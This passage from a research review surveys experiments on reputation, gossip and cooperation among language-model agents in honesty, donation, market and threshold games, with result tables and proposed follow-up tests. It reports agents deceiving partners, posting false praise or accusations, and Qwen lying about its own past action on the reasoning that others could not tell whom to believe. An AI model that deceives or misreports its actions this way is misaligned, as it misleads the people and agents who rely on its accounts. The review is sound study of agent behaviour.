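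The models seem to have used this information poorly. When a partner had deceived someone in the previous round, the models deceived it 80–100% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues don't report whether the models made exceptions for partners that had only punished a deceiver. If the models made no exceptions, they were treating a second-order record as a first-order one, and with g = ℓ no strict equilibrium with first-order records sustains honesty. The models were also less honest with partners that had just been honest than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little reward.

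The models were given no shared rule for judging records, so each had to interpret past lies and predict how others would interpret its own record. A separate model checked the written reasoning behind the decisions and found doubts about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases under reputation. It found no appeals to reciprocity under reputation, but some under repetition.

The mixed population made this harder. GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable", even after identifying the better action. Partners saw only the action itself, so they could not tell a random choice from a deliberate lie. The resulting punishments can spread among strangers.

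The evidence that richer histories do harm is weaker than it appears from the averages. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the discount factor and the number of visible rounds in the honesty game. In that game g = ℓ, so the average payoff equals the share of honest actions, with early rounds weighted more heavily.

| Discount factor | Rounds visible | Honest, simpler history | Honest, richer history |
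|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 54% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 42% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 32% | 41% |

The richer history did better in two of the five settings. Each combination ran only three times, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The main evidence against richer histories comes from the trust game, where the score fell from 67 to 43.

With the simpler history, honesty also fell as the discount factor δ rose, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The scoring method may explain part of this. Each experiment ran for a fixed number of rounds, and δ determined how much each round counted toward the score. The first round makes up about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but only a little over 10% at δ = 0.9. If agents start fairly honest and become less so, a higher δ lowers the score even if their behaviour is the same.

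People may have similar trouble with complex records. Tewolde and colleagues cite Milinski and colleagues (2001), in whose work simple first-order rules explained human behaviour better than rules that consider the reasons for past actions. They also cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001) suggesting that people give more under indirect than direct reciprocity, the reverse of the *CoopEval* result. That experiment is not a close comparison, because it tested whether people who had received help went on to help someone else.

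### Public gossip among copies of one model

Reputation worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its main game, a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Messages reach everyone instantly and remain readable, so the experiment is closer to a public registry of unverified reviews than to gossip that travels only between matched partners.

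Each population had nine agents running the same model. No pair met twice, so agents could not reciprocate directly. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. They also replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, with and without an agreed meaning. In another test, they let donors post their own accounts of what they had done, which could be false. The table shows how often donors helped.

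| Model | No gossip | Gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Gossip plus donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% | 22% |
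| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% | 71% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that without gossip, never helping is the only equilibrium. Their proof assumes agents react only to public information, which excludes contagion strategies like Ellison's. The zeros in the table therefore show only that most of these models didn't find such a strategy in a short game, not that none exists.

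Agents helped far more when they agreed on what a signal meant. Telling o4-mini agents that 1 is good and 0 is bad raised helping from 20% to 99%. Models have already learned the shared meaning of words such as "praise" and "criticism" from human text, but they need a convention to interpret a bare number. This is one reason the inconsistent rating scales in ERC-8004 matter.

Some models also responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. A donor gives up 1 now and can expect 5 at its next turn as recipient, so helping is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.2. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped at δ = 0.1, helped 80% of the time at δ = 0.5 and always helped at δ = 0.99. At the same values, o4-mini helped 1%, 97% and 98% of the time. GPT-4o mini helped at least 99% of the time at every δ, including where helping was not worthwhile.

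A known last round had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version where both agents act as donors at once, which is equivalent to the honesty game with g = ℓ = 0.25. When the prompt gave the number of rounds, the four reasoning models cooperated at most 5% of the time even with gossip, while GPT-4o mini still cooperated 84% of the time.

Gossip also helped in a market with six sellers and six buyers, where only sellers could cheat. Sellers chose high or low quality, and buyers chose an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one or no purchase. With reviews, high-quality production rose from 11% to 99% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the share of customised purchases rose from 8% to 95%. For GPT-4o mini, high-quality production rose only from 0% to 13%, and buyers stopped buying customised products.

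### When gossip is false

Agents sometimes posted false messages even when they had not been told to lie. In one case, Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing. In another, Qwen accused a donor of refusing to help when the donor had helped. Average cooperation in the main game still stayed fairly high.

Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. The regular agents could compare messages with their own experience and with other reports, so with most models they still earned more than the two liars. This test is fairly easy because two liars can't outnumber the honest witnesses in a small group, whereas Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers in ERC-8004's registries as likely Sybils.

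Letting donors report on themselves reduced helping more, even though the recipient still posted its own message and agents could compare the two accounts. Five models continued to help at least 71% of the time, but Llama fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi from 73% to 22% and Qwen from 69% to 0%. In one example, Qwen refused to help in the first round and claimed that it had helped. It reasoned that the recipient would contradict it but that others might not know whom to believe. The lie was short-sighted because agents end up with nothing when the whole population reasons this way.

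### Why the two experiments disagree

Public gossip produced far more cooperation than the histories in *CoopEval*, but the experiments differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that gossip works better than records.

| | *CoopEval*, honesty game | Gossip experiment, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | g = 1 | equivalent to g = 0.25 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Population | different models | copies of one model |
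| Evidence about a partner | recent actions | all messages, with judgements |
| Instructions | maximise own points | be self-interested, far-sighted and rational |

Each of the differences in this table could favour the gossip experiment. Copies of one model are likely to interpret a message the same way, which makes coordination easier. The gossip prompts also instructed agents to check whether changing their action in one round would raise their total payoff, and most versions also explained how to look for an equilibrium. Removing that explanation made no difference to the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, but it lowered Llama's rate of helping from 94% to 58% and raised Gemini's from 60% to 91%. With five runs per condition, some of these changes may be noise.

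Earlier experiments supplemented reputation in other ways. According to Zhu and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents use reputation scores to decide which connections to keep, but included some altruistic agents from the start. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that cooperation could evolve over generations of agents, depending on the starting conditions.

### Agents that cooperate out of habit

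High cooperation doesn't show that reputation keeps agents honest, because they might have cooperated without it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game without reputations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player can pay up to 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. When p is below one half, the group does best if nobody contributes.

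The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Several models could identify the plan with the higher expected payoff at each level of risk, but still contributed about the same amount.

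The models also adapted poorly to other players. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted partners that always contributed nothing, so the group could never reach its target. The best reply was also to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently.

Reputation works only if agents react to what others do. A population of habitually honest agents that never punish deception gives a deceiver no reason to stop.

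Cooperation can also be harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to describe strategies for three group games and then turn them into code, which let them test groups of up to 256 agents with little compute. Half the prompts were for selfish strategies and half for strategies that favour the group. When 512 simulated users copied whichever type of agent earned more, play in larger groups drifted towards selfish strategies and low payoffs.

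These players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so the experiment did not test individual reputation. Its outcome is consistent with Sugaya and Wolitzky's finding that a large group needs information about each member to sustain cooperation, but does not clearly support it, because every game had only 20 rounds.

### Testing the thresholds

None of these experiments comes close to the conditions under which the theorems' predictions are most distinctive. Agents in the main gossip game acted as donors only four times each. Players or witnesses saw every action correctly, so no honest act looked like deceit by accident. The groups with reputations were small, and the prompts stated every payoff, whereas a real agent may have to guess how much it would gain by lying.

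The agents also had nothing at stake beyond the points their prompts told them to maximise. In a real market, the operator keeps the money and may replace an agent that earns too little. Experimenters could imitate this by keeping or dropping models and prompts according to their payoffs. They should also repeat the tests on current models, since several of the models in the reputation experiments date from 2024 or 2025.

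A small change to *CoopEval* would test the theory of records. One group of agents would see only what a partner did in past meetings, and another would also see what others did to that partner (a second-order record). With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, either record can sustain honesty if there are no errors. With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, only the second-order record can sustain it in a strict equilibrium.

The most direct test of how much noise makes reputation fail would use Fudenberg and Wolitzky's threshold. With g = 0.5, honesty among strangers should collapse once fewer than about 89% of honest deals succeed. Fixed partners and strangers who can refuse a deal could still be mostly honest just below that level. An experimenter could run all three arrangements at success rates of 95%, 90%, 88% and 80%, in populations of a few hundred agents. After each meeting, newcomers with empty records would replace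 a tenth of the agents. Strategies written as code, as in Willis and colleagues, would keep the cost down.

A collapse at 95% would not refute the theorem, because the theoretical payoffs are upper limits and the agents might have failed to find the good equilibrium. Half the populations should therefore receive an explicit rule for when an agent loses its good standing, to separate failures of coordination from failures of incentives. If strangers who can't refuse a deal stayed honest at 80%, they would probably be acting out of habit. The experimenter could test this by adding one agent that always deceives and checking whether it earns more than the rest.
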